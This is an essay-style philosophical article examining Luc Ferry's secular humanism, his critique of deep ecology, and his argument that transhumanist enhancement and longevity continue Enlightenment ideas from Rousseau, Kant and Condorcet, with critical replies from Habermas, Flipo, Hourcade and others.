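# Luc Ferry's humanism and the claim that transhumanism is partly an heir of the Enlightenment

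## Luc Ferry and the idea that humans can break away from nature

Luc Ferry (born 1951), a French philosopher who was minister of education from 2002 to 2004, defends much of transhumanism as a continuation of Enlightenment humanism. He became known in 1985 with *La pensée 68*, a polemic he wrote with Alain Renaut against the "anti-humanism" of Michel Foucault, Jacques Derrida, Pierre Bourdieu and Jacques Lacan, who in different ways treated the free and responsible subject as an illusion. *Le nouvel ordre écologique*, an attack on radical environmentalism, won the Prix Médicis for essays in 1992, and *L'homme-Dieu*, on what can still be sacred in a secular society, followed in 1996. His main book on transhumanism, *La révolution transhumaniste*, was published in 2016. Aspen France, a policy forum, presents it as a study of the revolution in the techno-sciences and its impact on medicine.

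Transhumanism is the project of using technology to improve human capacities and lengthen healthy life beyond what healing requires. A medical or technical change that raises a capacity instead of curing an illness is called an enhancement. In *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?*, Ferry (2023) describes the project's central aim as longevity, with people staying young and well to 130, 140 or even 150. He uses "posthumanism" for the hope of leaving the human condition altogether, through immortality, uploaded minds or conscious machines, a hope he considers absurd. (His usage is distinct from academic "critical posthumanism", a school in the humanities that questions the special standing of the human.) Secular humanism, the tradition Ferry claims as his own, holds that human beings are the source and object of the highest values, without appeal to God or a cosmic order.

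Ferry takes a broad view of who counts as an heir of the Enlightenment. In an interview with Charles (1998), in *Luc Ferry ou le pari de la liberté*, he allowed that even the thinkers he had attacked in 1985 carried on part of its work, since they too wanted to free people from illusions. His case for including transhumanism rests on two older ideas. The first is that freedom is what is sacred in human beings. The second, on which his account of freedom depends, is that humans can break away from nature (*arrachement à la nature*), meaning that they can act against instinct and against what nature has given them.

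### Rousseau's pigeon and Kant's witness

Ferry takes the idea from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), often called the second Discourse. Rousseau argues that free will, rather than reason, separates humans from animals. Animals have ideas because they have senses, he says, and they even combine those ideas up to a point, so humans differ from them in this respect only in degree. But nature alone directs what an animal does, while a human being has a share in his own actions as a free agent. An animal therefore cannot depart from the rule nature sets for it, even when departing would save it. A pigeon would starve beside a dish of the finest meats, and a cat on a heap of fruit or grain, though either could live well on the food it disdains if it thought of trying some. Humans depart from the rule constantly, and often to their own harm. Rousseau writes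 that "the will still speaks when nature is silent", which is why dissolute people carry their excesses as far as fever and death.

The example illustrates Rousseau's thesis but is weak evidence for it. Cats cannot live on grain because they need nutrients that only animal tissue supplies, and many animals, such as rats and crows, readily try new foods.

Immanuel Kant adopted the contrast and added, in his lectures on pedagogy (published in 1803), that humans are the only creatures that need education. Instinct makes an animal everything it can be from the start, but humans must use their own reason to work out a plan of conduct. Because they are born unable to do so, others must at first do it for them. Kant's 1784 essay on universal history makes the same point about the species as a whole, arguing that humans must produce out of themselves whatever goes beyond the mechanical ordering of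 animal life.

Kant also argues that people can act against even their strongest inclinations. In an example from the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), a prince threatens a man with immediate death unless he gives false evidence against an honest person whom the prince wants to destroy. The man may not dare to say whether he would refuse, but he will admit without hesitation that he *could*, however much he loves his life. He knows that he could refuse because he knows that he ought to.

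Rousseau's drinker and Kant's witness both act against their natural impulses, but only the witness does something admirable. The witness's refusal to lie is good because there is a duty not to cause an innocent person's death by false testimony. The power to depart from nature makes both morality and drinking oneself to death possible, which will matter when Ferry applies the idea to medicine.

### A being without an essence

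In *Le nouvel ordre écologique* (English edition, *The New Ecological Order*, 1995), Ferry defines humans by this power to break away from nature. The central sentence of the opening chapter, "Antinatural Man", is often quoted by both admirers and opponents: "his essence is that he has no essence". For Ferry, humans have no fixed programme and can distance themselves from any code in which someone tries to enclose them.

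These codes include social ones. Ferry told Charles that people start out stuck in a class, a nation, a language and often a religion, and that freedom is the capacity to pull away from all of these as well as from biology. He likes a phrase of the French revolutionary Rabaut Saint-Étienne, "our history is not our code", and adds that our nature is not our code either. This idea provides a political argument against racism. Racism assigns a group of people an essence, so if humans have none, its basic premise is false. The Declaration of 1789 likewise gives rights to human beings whatever community they come from.

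Ferry's claim that humans can break away from nature is more modest than it sounds. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, he distinguishes a situation from a determination. A person's sex, body and social inheritance are situations. They strongly influence what someone does and often settle it, but not always, and freedom is the margin that remains. Ferry also concedes that no evidence could ever refute the existence of this margin. He and his friend André Comte-Sponville, a follower of Spinoza who holds that everything happens by necessity, agreed that each of them starts from a metaphysical postulate. This is candid, but it means that a determinist can accept every observation about cats, pigeons and brave witnesses and still deny that anybody has ever broken away from anything.

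Ferry next uses the definition to decide who can hold rights. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer bases moral claims on the capacity to suffer, which animals share. Ferry holds that the ability to stand back from one's interests confers dignity and makes humans alone legal subjects. On this view, humans have duties towards animals, but animals have no rights.

The most damaging criticisms of this premise concern the line between humans and animals. Wolfe (1997), in *Old Orders for New*, objects that Ferry keeps presenting differences of degree as differences of kind. Ferry considers possible counterexamples, such as the apparent suicide of whales and the use of tools by some species, but replies that animals never pass on their departures from nature to the next generation as a history. Wolfe cites the primatologist Jane Goodall, who reports that chimpanzee groups in different parts of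 Africa have their own tool-using traditions, which the young learn by watching. Some humans also lack the freedom that is supposed to confer dignity. Ferry says that respect is due to humankind even in those who show only its "residual signs". Wolfe and David Olivier, a French writer for animal liberation, object that this protects people because of their species, since by Ferry's own criterion a healthy adult chimpanzee has a better claim than they do.

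Giddy (2024), who is sympathetic to Ferry, offers the most promising repair of his view in *Ecomodernism*. Giddy places human freedom at the far end of a spectrum that begins with sensation, which already gives any conscious animal some distance from the matter acting on it. Human language then opens a world of meaning without limits. This account preserves human freedom without a sharp divide between humans and other animals. Ferry can accept that change as far as transhumanism goes, because the argument about medicine requires only that humans can change what nature has given them, not that they are the only beings who can.

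### The quarrel with the ecologists

Ferry's main target in 1992 was deep ecology, a movement that the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess founded in the 1970s. Its platform, which Naess drew up with the American George Sessions, states that all life has value in itself, whatever its use to humans, and that non-human life can flourish only if the human population falls substantially.

Ferry argues that an ethics that claims to have left the human standpoint behind contradicts itself, because valuing is something humans do. A person who wants a valley kept for its trees is expressing a human judgement about it, as is a person who wants a holiday resort there. Ferry adds that facts about nature do not create duties by themselves. The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott had argued from the findings of ecology, and from everyone's interest in life and health, that people ought not to violate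 the integrity of the natural environment. According to Giddy, Ferry holds that this "ought" binds only those who are aiming at health, which is a relative value. The book became notorious for its political charge, in which Ferry compares deep ecology with the Nazi laws of 1933 to 1935 on animals, hunting and nature protection, and finds in both a hatred of liberal, uprooted modernity.

Naess largely did not hold the views that Ferry attacks, according to Flipo (2010) in *La "deep ecology", un intégrisme menaçant ou un libéralisme non-moderne ?*. French readers had known deep ecology mainly through Ferry for nearly twenty years when a translation of Naess's principal book appeared, and Flipo compares the two texts. Naess denies that science can supply principles of action. He describes himself as a reformist and leaves ultimate ends to individual choice. He distrusts sentiment in politics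 and rejects the cult of life because it had been used to justify social Darwinism and fascism (he had himself been in the wartime resistance). By "intrinsic value" he means that nature is never merely a means, which extends Kant's rule about persons to nature without making nature absolute. He does reject the belief that market exchange and new technology can go on replacing every resource they use up. Flipo adds that Ferry concedes a good deal of this. Ferry also says that humans may use plants and animals but not at will, and that ecosystems are mostly better arranged than the things people build.

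Ferry's text supports a reply to Flipo. The platform does speak of values independent of human purposes, and Ferry quotes Naess as suggesting an ideal human population of 100 million and reasonably asks how anyone proposes to get there. Flipo grants that Naess wanted to change the whole civilisation, that the dangers Ferry describes are real, and that "rights" for nature make little legal sense. Still, Flipo's argument is stronger on Naess himself and his politics. Ferry's logical point that humans have to decide what nature is worth still holds, and Naess, as Flipo reads him, would accept it.

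The economist Jean-Charles Hourcade, in *Notes d'humeur sur "Le nouvel ordre écologique"* (1993), agrees that an anti-humanist ecology exists and deserves refutation, but objects that Ferry includes far too many people in it. The jurist Marie-Angèle Hermitte had proposed making an ecosystem a subject of law, which Ferry considers a threat to the humanist tradition. But in her scheme people choose the zone for its interest and a committee of people speaks for it, so the whole arrangement is a human decision. Hourcade thinks Ferry similarly misreads two philosophers. When Michel Serres says that morality is becoming "objective", he means that a community needs some shared reference point, which the consequences of pollution might provide. When Hans Jonas speaks of ends in nature, he is asking humans to take responsibility for the world, not to worship it.

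Hourcade's deeper objection is that Ferry reduces the Enlightenment to uprooting. Hourcade agrees that Enlightenment thinkers fought against whatever confines people to a destiny fixed in advance, but says this did not rule out a sense of limits or a duty to pass on what one has inherited. Rousseau is not simply "antinature" either. He thinks that natural emotion is virtuous and protects people from pride, and that the simple life is good for them.

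Ferry answers the charge about uprooting in the last pages of his book, where he praises Notre-Dame and the great mosque of Kairouan as both rooted and universal. He made the same point to Charles about Mozart, who began from one place and one tradition and reached everybody. For him, breaking away begins a move from the particular to the universal. Rather late in the book, he also grants that Serres is using a metaphor and that Jonas is deeper than the polemic suggests. By 2021, in *Les sept écologies*, he was arguing for an "ecomodernism" that would separate economic growth from environmental damage.

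Hourcade is right about Rousseau, though. The second Discourse traces inequality and many other miseries to the same power that distinguishes humans from other animals. Kant opens the relevant passage of his 1784 essay by saying that *nature has willed* that humans should make themselves, which is hard to square with reading him as an opponent of nature. Ferry inherits from both of them the thesis that humans can break away from nature, but the conviction that it is generally good for them to do so has to come from somewhere else.

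### Why Cicero has no authority over old age

Ferry uses the same premise in his defence of transhumanism, thirty years after his book on ecology. Nature, he says, is not sacred, still less a moral model. Unless human decisions correct it, it eliminates the weak, the sick, the old and the disabled, just as big cats always eat the antelope with a broken leg first. It was the Nazis, he argues, who took natural selection as a model. By contrast, he calls all the things modern societies are proudest of "antinatural": pensions, free schooling and health care, the protection of disabled people, democracy and modern medicine. Nicole Eizner had already drawn the same conclusion about democracy in *L'écologisme*, a sympathetic review of the 1992 book on ecology.

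Ferry then turns to the wisdom that would have people accept ageing. His example is Cicero's dialogue *De senectute* (*On Old Age*), written in 44 BC. Cicero advises his readers to follow nature as they would a god. He argues that nature arranged the earlier ages of life admirably and is unlikely to have written the last act badly, as a poor playwright might. Life ripens and falls like fruit, he says, and to resist is to repeat the Giants' war against the gods. He concludes that we must consider everything that accords with nature good. Ferry answers that this advice is only as convincing as the belief that the cosmos is a divine and just order. Without that belief, the statement "it is natural to grow old and die at eighty" only describes how things have been in the past.

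Ferry's argument shifts between two meanings of "nature". Cicero means a rational order that gives each stage of life its proper character, whereas the nature that kills the antelope is Darwin's natural selection. The Stoics never recommended following natural selection, so showing that it is cruel does not refute them. Ferry's argument therefore depends on a further claim, that after Darwin there is no other nature left to follow. Most secular readers will accept this, but a believer who holds that God gave human nature its form will not.

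Ferry's picture of nature is also too dark. Natural selection has no aims, and it has produced parental care and cooperation as well as predators. This does not weaken his conclusion, because anyone who proposes to imitate nature must first choose which parts to imitate, and the standard for choosing must come from outside nature.

### From "not wrong" to "good"

So the negative half of the argument holds, and calling enhancement unnatural is not enough to condemn it. If it were, vaccination and old-age pensions would be condemned too, and hardly anyone who calls life extension unnatural wants to give those up. People who make the objection need to say what else is wrong with enhancement, for instance that it is dangerous, unfair, or done to children who cannot consent. Those complaints do not appeal to nature as an authority, and the argument about Cicero does not answer them.

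Nothing so far shows that enhancement is good, as the examples in the 2023 article illustrate. Ferry says that when a child has a disease caused by a single faulty gene and doctors can replace the gene, they must do so, because the human genome is neither sacred nor untouchable. But the absence of a taboo only makes the treatment permissible. If doctors have a duty to treat the child, it is because the child is ill. Ferry then moves straight on to a transplanted heart that performs better than the one a person was born with, and asks why anybody should abstain. That is a fair question for someone who believes in a natural law, but it gives a person who is content with his heart no reason to replace it.

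Others have drawn different conclusions from the same premise. Olivier fully agrees that nature offers no moral guidance, but sees this as a reason to stop eating animals, since "eating meat is natural" is then no excuse. Eizner welcomed the 1992 book and ended by wondering whether biology's new powers might call into question what is human in humanity, and whether the possession of nature was about to become the possession of man.

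The most awkward evidence comes from Ferry himself, who argued against the deep ecologists that self-preservation is no moral imperative. In a passage that Wolfe quotes with approval, Ferry points out that a person may prefer "a life that is short but good" to a long and boring one, and that health is not an absolute value for everyone or in all circumstances. It is a good argument, and it applies as much to living to 150 as to Callicott. Someone who declines another seventy years also acts against instinct, perhaps the strongest there is, and on Ferry's definition exercises human freedom as fully as someone who accepts them.

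Cicero makes a version of this point that doesn't depend on the cosmos. He asks why old age would be less of a burden to a man who lived eight hundred years than to one who lived eighty, and argues that even a short life is long enough to live wisely and honourably. To answer him, Ferry has to say what the extra years would be for. He uses another idea from the second Discourse, perfectibility, which holds that humans can go on learning and changing, and that old age takes back what they have gained.

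## Perfectibility from Rousseau to Condorcet, and the claim that transhumanism inherits it

Rousseau introduces perfectibility shortly after his example of the pigeon and the cat. He expects the dispute over free will to continue, so he offers a second difference between humans and animals that he thinks nobody can dispute, "the ability to perfect oneself". With the help of circumstances, this faculty develops all the others, both in each person and in the species. Animals, he says, stop developing after a few months, and their species remain the same even after a thousand years.

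Rousseau argues that perfectibility also makes decline possible, and he uses this to explain why only humans are liable to become senile. In his view, an animal has acquired nothing, so it has nothing to lose and always keeps its instinct, whereas an old man loses all that perfectibility had let him acquire and falls lower than the animal.

Ferry quotes this passage as his answer to Cicero. He argues that if freedom and history distinguish humans, and if education can last a lifetime, then only biology ends that education. In old age people lose strength, mobility and the quick intelligence of a scientist in his prime. They die, he says, just as they were beginning to be a little less stupid. People would therefore use the extra years to learn, and he insists that he wants to prolong youth, not old age.

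This answers Cicero's point, since a being who can always learn more has no obvious last act, but only for people who would use the time to learn. Ferry raises this doubt himself in *La revolución transhumanista*, the Spanish edition of his 2016 book, where he asks what would be left to learn after endless decades, and whether people would still want to work, fall in love or have children. He tends to think that those who love life would be ingenious enough to cope, but this is a guess about temperament. He also overstates when he says that to age is to lose part of one's freedom, "that is to say, of one's humanity". Taken literally, this would make a person with dementia less human than a healthy one, yet Ferry had argued in 1992 that respect is due even where only traces of freedom remain.

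A bigger problem is that the quotation omits Rousseau's next sentence, where he says it would be sad to have to agree that this "almost unlimited faculty is the source of all man's misfortunes", that it draws people out of a condition in which they would have spent peaceful and innocent days, and that in the long run it makes man a tyrant over himself and over nature. Rousseau also wasn't looking for a way to put off old age. Elsewhere in the same Discourse he calls it the ill that human help can least relieve. The anthropologist Jorion, in *Humanism and its Discontents*, cites a letter in which Rousseau compares civilisation to old age, saying that society comes to the species as decrepitude comes to the individual, and that peoples need arts, laws and governments as the old need crutches.

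Herbrechter (2024), in *Perfectibilities, or, How (Not) to Improve Humans*, borrows the historian of philosophy Bertrand Binoche's description of Rousseau's idea as perfectibility without perfection. The faculty makes change possible but doesn't direct it toward any goal, and in individuals it most often shows itself in decline. So here too, Ferry can take from Rousseau the idea that humans have the power to change, but no assurance that using it is good.

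### Condorcet and the length of life

The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a mathematician and a politician of the Revolution, is a much better ancestor for transhumanism. He wrote his *Esquisse d'un tableau historique des progrès de l'esprit humain* while hiding from the Jacobin government, and he died in prison before it was published in 1795. The book divides history into ten epochs, the last of which is the future.

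By then, on Binoche's account, as Herbrechter summarises it, a faculty that merely reacted to circumstances had turned during the eighteenth century into a spontaneous tendency towards improvement. Condorcet credited the idea to his mentor, the economist and minister Turgot, and passed over Rousseau. Jorion thinks this was tactical, because Rousseau inspired Condorcet's enemies Robespierre and Saint-Just. That may be part of the reason, but even without that motive Condorcet had good reason to name Turgot, who had lectured on the successive advances of the human mind in 1750, five years before the second Discourse, and saw them as improvements.

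Keith Michael Baker, who translated the tenth epoch of *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 2004, warns that "perfectibility" suggests absolute perfection more strongly in modern English than it did in eighteenth-century French, and he mostly prefers "betterment".

Condorcet, in *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the English version of 1796, first argues that knowledge can keep growing even if human brains stay as they are. People bring scattered facts under more general ones and find simpler methods, so a young man leaving school may know more mathematics than Newton did. He then asks whether the faculties themselves, and the body they depend on, can also improve. He observes that breeds of plants and animals improve or degenerate, and says this law extends to humans. He says life will be lengthened by better medicine, food and housing, by moderate exercise,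 and by the end of extreme poverty and enormous wealth, which he considers the two most active causes of physical decline. He predicts that medicine will eventually eliminate contagious and hereditary diseases. A time may come when people die only from extraordinary accidents or a slow decay of their powers, and the interval between birth and that decay will have "no assignable limit".

Condorcet immediately adds, "Certainly man will not become immortal". As a mathematician, he explains what he means by an indefinite increase. The length of life might keep rising towards a ceiling that it never reaches. If it rose from 80 to 100 years, then to 110, then to 115, with each gain half the size of the one before, it would always be rising but would never reach 120. Or it might eventually pass any figure, as it would if every century added one year. Everyone would still die in either case. Condorcet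 says that nobody knows which of the two applies to human life, or whether nature has fixed a limit at all.

Thomas Malthus replied in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that a limit can exist even if nobody can say where it lies. Breeders, he argued, can keep making the heads and legs of sheep smaller without knowing where they will have to stop, but they will never get them down to the size of a rat's. Condorcet's first case already allows for such a limit. Malthus suspected that this case was the true one, and the record so far does not refute him. As Ferry points out, life expectancy at birth is different from longevity. Life expectancy has risen greatly thanks to medicine and better living conditions, much as Condorcet predicted. But Jeanne Calment's 122 years remain the longest life on record, and there were already centenarians in antiquity. Ferry puts his hope in newer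 work, above all Shinya Yamanaka's demonstration that adult cells can return to a state like that of embryonic stem cells, which in his view shows that cellular ageing can be reversed. That result concerns cells, and it has not yet extended the longest human lifespan.

Condorcet also foresaw the objection that, as industry improved and each generation was better provided for, the population would outgrow its means of existence. He answered that by then people would understand that their duty to the unborn was to give them happiness rather than mere existence, and would have fewer children. His hopes extended beyond health. Since domestic breeds pass on their qualities, he thought parents might pass on improved strength and sharper senses, and perhaps intellect and moral feeling too, because education might itself modify the organs on which these depend. Biologists have since largely abandoned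 the idea that children inherit what their parents learned. He ends by picturing humanity released from "the dominion of chance".

Condorcet's view is very close to Ferry's, who defends a much longer healthy life, though not immortality, with less left to luck. But Condorcet's means are different, mostly public health and a fairer distribution of wealth. Only his conjectures about heredity go beyond keeping people well.

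### The second humanism

Ferry aligned himself with this tradition in a debate with François-Xavier Bellamy, a philosopher and conservative politician, which FigaroVox published on 1 April 2016. De Lorgeril (2019), in *L'homme du futur*, quotes him as claiming the "second humanism", which holds that the human being, unlike the animals, "is not imprisoned in a natural programme". Ferry explicitly set aside the objections of Christian humanism, which honours human beings as creatures with a given nature. His phrase connects the break with nature to perfectibility, because if no natural programme determines how humans live, they can change themselves over the course of history, and improving the body can be part of that history just as founding schools is.

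De Lorgeril, writing in a Catholic review, replies that Ferry has misunderstood what Christians mean by nature. They mean a store of possibilities that culture reveals and develops, with limits and a harmony that common sense can perceive, not the state people would be in if they let their nails and beards grow. This is a better account than the one Ferry usually attacks, and it leaves room for medicine and a good deal of progress. De Lorgeril cites the theologian Henri de Lubac in favour of a "Christian Prometheus" who fights against fate. But people have later moved many of the limits that common sense perceived, and de Lorgeril himself says that the defence of human nature ultimately needs God's plan for it, which a secular reader has no reason to accept.

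De Lorgeril agrees with Ferry about the genealogy, however, and calls transhumanism the most recent variant of atheist humanism. Herbrechter, a critical posthumanist who criticises transhumanism from the opposite direction, says that transhumanists are only taking the mainstream humanist notion of perfectibility "to its logical conclusion". Neither means this as praise. Their agreement is some evidence that transhumanism descends from humanism, because the two opponents have so little in common. The sociologist Nicolas Le Dévédec and the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier deny this descent.

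### From chance to choice

Descent from the Enlightenment would not by itself justify transhumanism, so Ferry also argues that transhumanism continues what modern democracies already do. Welfare states fought economic and social inequality. Ferry says that rich and poor children have the same teachers, and that he knows of no doctor who treats patients according to their wealth. In this argument, it is now time to fight natural inequality too, because the genetic lottery is blind, amoral and unjust. When a child is born with a genetic disease, nature has "bugged"; the parents have done nothing wrong and God has not punished them. Ferry sums up the change in an English phrase, "from chance to choice", which is also the title of a book on genetics and justice that Allen Buchanan and three other philosophers published in 2000.

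The picture of the welfare state is rosy, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Nobody deserves to be born poor or with a faulty gene, so if being born poor is a reason for society to help, being born with a faulty gene is too. Condorcet had drawn nearly the same parallel. He thought good instruction corrects the natural inequality of people's faculties, as good laws remedy the natural inequality in their means of subsistence. Ferry adds genetics to education as a way to correct unequal faculties.

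How well the lottery argument applies depends on the case. Doctors might treat the child with the single-gene disease by using CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to replace the gene. This is healing, and the argument fits it exactly, because the child was worse off through bad luck and the treatment would give him what most people have from birth.

A heart that outperforms a natural one is a harder case. If the patient's own heart is failing, the operation heals him up to the level of a healthy heart and enhances him beyond it. If he was healthy to begin with, the whole operation is enhancement, and the lottery argument no longer applies, because somebody with an ordinary heart has suffered no injustice that society ought to repair. Ferry instead defends this case by arguing that the new heart would make life more pleasant and prolong youth. Those are good reasons for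 wanting one, but they do not oblige the welfare state to provide it, and if only the rich can buy such hearts, the inequality that Ferry wants to fight will grow. He conceded in 2016 that new medical powers would probably bring greater and less bearable inequalities.

Transhumanists often deny that the line between healing and enhancing matters. Their favourite illustration, the 2016 book reports, is of two men about 1.45 metres tall, one because of a childhood illness and the other because his parents are short. Both suffer from it in a society that prizes height, so transhumanists ask why we should treat one and abandon the other. This is a strong argument against making the *cause* of a disadvantage decisive. But it introduces another limit, since it justifies treating people who suffer and doesn't cover those who merely want more. Height is also an awkward example, because being tall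 is an advantage only while others are shorter, whereas a stronger heart is good for its owner whatever hearts other people have.

Ferry's example of the blurred line is an implant for retinitis pigmentosa, a degenerative disease that is gradually blinding some 40,000 people in France. A chip behind the retina turns light into electrical signals, which travel along the optic nerve to the brain. An Englishwoman who had been blind since childhood, and had never seen her two daughters' faces, said she felt like a child on Christmas Day after the operation. The implant was meant as a cure, but it also produced a hybrid of human and machine. According to *L'éternité et après*, a review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, Ferry then imagines such a chip giving people the eyesight of an eagle, which the reviewer thinks may reveal more about Ferry's fears than about any real danger.

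Ageing is the hardest case to classify because everyone ages, so it is not a departure from the normal. When Ferry described his book to his friend Comte-Sponville, Comte-Sponville replied that old age and death could hardly count as diseases. Ferry agreed, but then quoted Comte-Sponville's own philosophical dictionary, which defines ageing as a wearing out that reduces a living being's power to exist, think and act. He asks why, if almost everybody would rather avoid ageing, we should not treat it as an evil to be rid of where possible. This argument rests on the harm ageing does, so it does not depend on whether doctors call ageing a disease. Ferry still needs to take the biology seriously, and he reports a warning from the geneticist Axel Kahn that an organism is a whole, so improving one part may cause disaster in another.

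### The charge of eugenics

Critics call all this eugenics. Ferry answers that in a sense they are right, but that using the word doesn't settle the matter. He calls the new eugenics "the exact inverse" of the old, which eliminated the weak, because it would repair the injustice that nature has done to them, and would do so by free choice.

The contrast holds for the child with the single-gene disease, who is alive and benefits from the treatment. It holds less well for embryo selection, where parents choose which embryo to implant and nobody is repaired. The old eugenics was also not only a programme of extermination. Many of its supporters were progressives who believed they were sparing future people misery, and they worked through sterilisation laws in democracies such as the United States and Sweden. Those laws were wrong chiefly because they were coercive, and good intentions did not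 excuse the coercion. Ferry's answer therefore depends mainly on his appeal to free choice.

The history is also less straightforward than Ferry makes it. He dates transhumanism to the United States in the 1990s, whereas de Lorgeril traces it to the British biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word in 1957. De Lorgeril says Huxley meant it as a new name for eugenics, because the old one had become unusable. Huxley was certainly a eugenicist, but his 1957 essay is mostly about giving people the conditions in which to realise their possibilities, so de Lorgeril goes too far in treating the word as a mere change of label. Condorcet took his evidence from the breeding of domestic animals, though he did not propose selecting human parents.

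### The love match and the child who did not choose

The third argument centres on free choice. In Ferry's terms, transhumanism moves people from heteronomy, where something is imposed on them from outside like fate, to autonomy, where they freely choose what happens. He compares this to marriage, which parents and villages once arranged and couples now decide for themselves. He sees in both the same democratic movement, which steadily reduces whatever determines people against their will.

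The comparison works well for an adult who wants a better heart or a longer youth, because the person who chooses also lives with the result. With an embryo, it counts against Ferry. The parents choose the genome and the child has to live with it, which from the child's side looks more like an arranged marriage than a love match.

Jürgen Habermas bases his objection on this point in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). People whose parents designed some of their traits, he argues, may be unable to see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives. They may experience their bodies as made rather than grown, which blurs Kant's distinction between persons and things. Their relation to their parents is also unequal, because their parents have fixed a plan that they can neither answer nor revise. Habermas makes an exception for preventing grave disease, because we can presume the future child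 would agree. He would therefore allow Ferry's single-gene case but resist much of what comes after it.

In *Transumanismo*, a critical review of the 2016 book, Vilaça (2022) calls Ferry's four objections to Habermas pertinent but doesn't say what they are. Ferry's general position supports at least two replies to Habermas. First, no child has ever chosen its genes, so leaving them to chance gives it no autonomy that the parents could take away. Second, a genome is a situation in Sartre's sense, like a native language, which influences a person without determining what he does. Parents choose the language too, and nobody thinks this turns the child into a thing.

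Both replies are good, but if a designed genome leaves the child's freedom intact, as the second holds, then so did an undesigned one, and the move "from chance to choice" increases the parents' autonomy but not the child's. The child may get better health or wider abilities, but these need a separate defence. Travier presents both the argument that greater physical or intellectual capacity increases what a child can do, and so its freedom, and Habermas's view that the parents' choice turns the child into their creation. Much depends on what the parents choose. Resistance to disease is useful in almost any life the child might later want, but a body built for one sport is useful mainly in the life the parents had in mind, and in that case Habermas's worry seems right.

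In the introduction to the 2016 book, Ferry says that if surgeons could one day repair defective genes in an embryo, there would be no reasonable grounds for opposing it. That conclusion is too quick, even for disease, because an error in an embryo would spread through the whole body and could pass to descendants, who cannot consent any more than the embryo can. Ferry opens the book with the Chinese team that tried to edit the genomes of more than eighty human embryos in 2015, and complains that outsiders could not find out what rules the team had followed.

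### Who would write the rules

Ferry therefore wants law to regulate enhancement, as it regulates every other freedom. He is a liberal in economics because he believes no other system produces wealth, but he thinks the state must define the common good. He calls the American and Chinese technology giants that pay for much of the research monstrous oligopolies, and he distrusts any company powerful enough to escape political control. He does not think their money discredits the project, which would continue in laboratories without them. He also rejects blanket caution. In a line that Vilaça quotes, he writes that even aspirin would no longer be on sale if people had always followed the precautionary principle.

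Vilaça agrees that leaving enhancement to the market could produce worse inequalities than today's, and notes that some defenders of enhancement, such as Buchanan and James Hughes, also reject a free market in it. But he observes that Ferry has no scheme of regulation to propose, and little hope that states or international bodies would have the power, or even the will, to impose one on the companies. This is a serious gap, because two of Ferry's arguments depend on the content of the rules. His appeal to the welfare state requires that people who cannot pay also get the treatments, and his appeal to autonomy requires some limit on what parents may choose for a child.

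## What Ferry holds sacred in humans, and why posthumanism is rejected

Any rule about what parents or companies may do to people depends on a view of what people are worth. Ferry set out his view in *L'homme-Dieu ou le sens de la vie*, twenty years before his book on transhumanism. It also underlies his refusal to believe in uploaded minds and conscious machines.

Ferry's book, published in English as *Man Made God*, is about where people can find meaning once they no longer believe in a divine revelation. He argues that secular humanism has transformed the sacred since the eighteenth century without destroying it, through two converging movements. The first is the humanisation of the divine. Ferry's evidence is the Catholic Church's effort to counter a growing rejection of dogma by putting its tradition into contemporary language. His chapter covers figures from Pope John Paul II to Eugen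 Drewermann, a German theologian and psychotherapist who reads the Gospel stories as symbols of inner life. The second movement is the divinisation of the human, which Ferry traces to the birth of modern love and of humanitarianism. Both demand concern for others and sometimes self-sacrifice.

Ferry does not think morality is enough to give life meaning. He told Charles that if everybody respected everyone else's freedom and interests, there would be no more massacres, but people would still not know what makes a life good. He had once believed that secular morality could leave that question to each individual, but he now considered this short-sighted. His own answer is love, together with the effort to become an irreplaceable individual who can know and love others. This is also a fuller answer than lifelong education to what a longer life would be for.

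### Values worth a life

Ferry calls his position transcendental humanism. It holds that some values are above life itself and that people find them only within human consciousness, without needing a revelation. "Transcendent" usually describes something outside the world, as God is, but Ferry means that justice, truth, beauty or the love of another person binds people in a way that a mere preference does not. He writes that people perceive these values as belonging to them and yet forever escaping them.

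Ferry's main example is the willingness to risk one's life. GERFLINT's *L'Homme-Dieu ou le sens de la vie*, a selection of passages from the book, includes his remark that he would be "a poor man" if there were no beings or values for which he was in some way ready to risk his life, because that would mean he did not love. A mother who runs into a burning house for her child puts something above her own survival. Ferry thinks a being who knows it will die and still risks its life has a relation to something beyond time.

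Ferreira (2018), in *Liberdade e aperfeiçoamento humano*, quotes a similar passage from *La sagesse des Modernes*, Ferry and Comte-Sponville's 1998 book of debates. In it, Ferry describes an absolute that exists here and now, unlike the ones that Christianity and communism always postpone. On Ferreira's reading, sacrifice for politics, communism or faith is no longer a realistic option, which leaves respect for the sacredness of other people.

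The example shows that people value some things more than staying alive, but not that they are right to, since a suicide bomber also values something above his life. Many animals also risk death for their young, presumably without any thought of eternity. Ferry can reply that humans can ask whether the sacrifice is justified, but then the quality of their reasons matters more than their readiness to die.

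According to Ferreira, Ferry uses the term "man-God" to express the sacredness of each individual, not to credit humans with God's attributes or perfection. Ferry also opposes the idea that humans who think themselves divine may dominate others. His term is easy to misread, especially since Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* (2016) used a similar phrase for humans who acquire godlike powers through technology. In Ferry's sense, a person with an ordinary heart and an unedited genome is therefore already as sacred as anyone can be, and no enhancement could add to that. Ferry's book gives a reason to care about people's suffering, including the suffering of old age, but it ranks survival below love and justice.

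### A robot that is harmful but not wicked

Ferry bases this sacredness on freedom, and he argues for freedom by imagining a robot programmed to kill. People would call the robot harmful and might try to destroy it, but they could not call it wicked or hold its acts against it, because it could not choose to do anything else. Ferry thinks this is why science-fiction films give such robots a metallic voice and a glassy eye. People do call some human acts wicked, however, and he concludes that we must suppose humans can choose between good and evil if those words are to mean anything.

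Ferry aims this argument at materialism, the view that mind and will are wholly products of matter. He thinks that if materialism were true, a murderer would differ from the robot only in being more complicated, and humanity would be reduced to "a simple natural mechanics". In the 1990s he saw materialism as a present danger. He told Charles that it had faded from French thought along with Marxism but was coming back through biologists such as Jean-Pierre Changeux, who looked for the natural foundations of ethics. Ferry was running a seminar on the subject with the biologist Jean-Didier Vincent.

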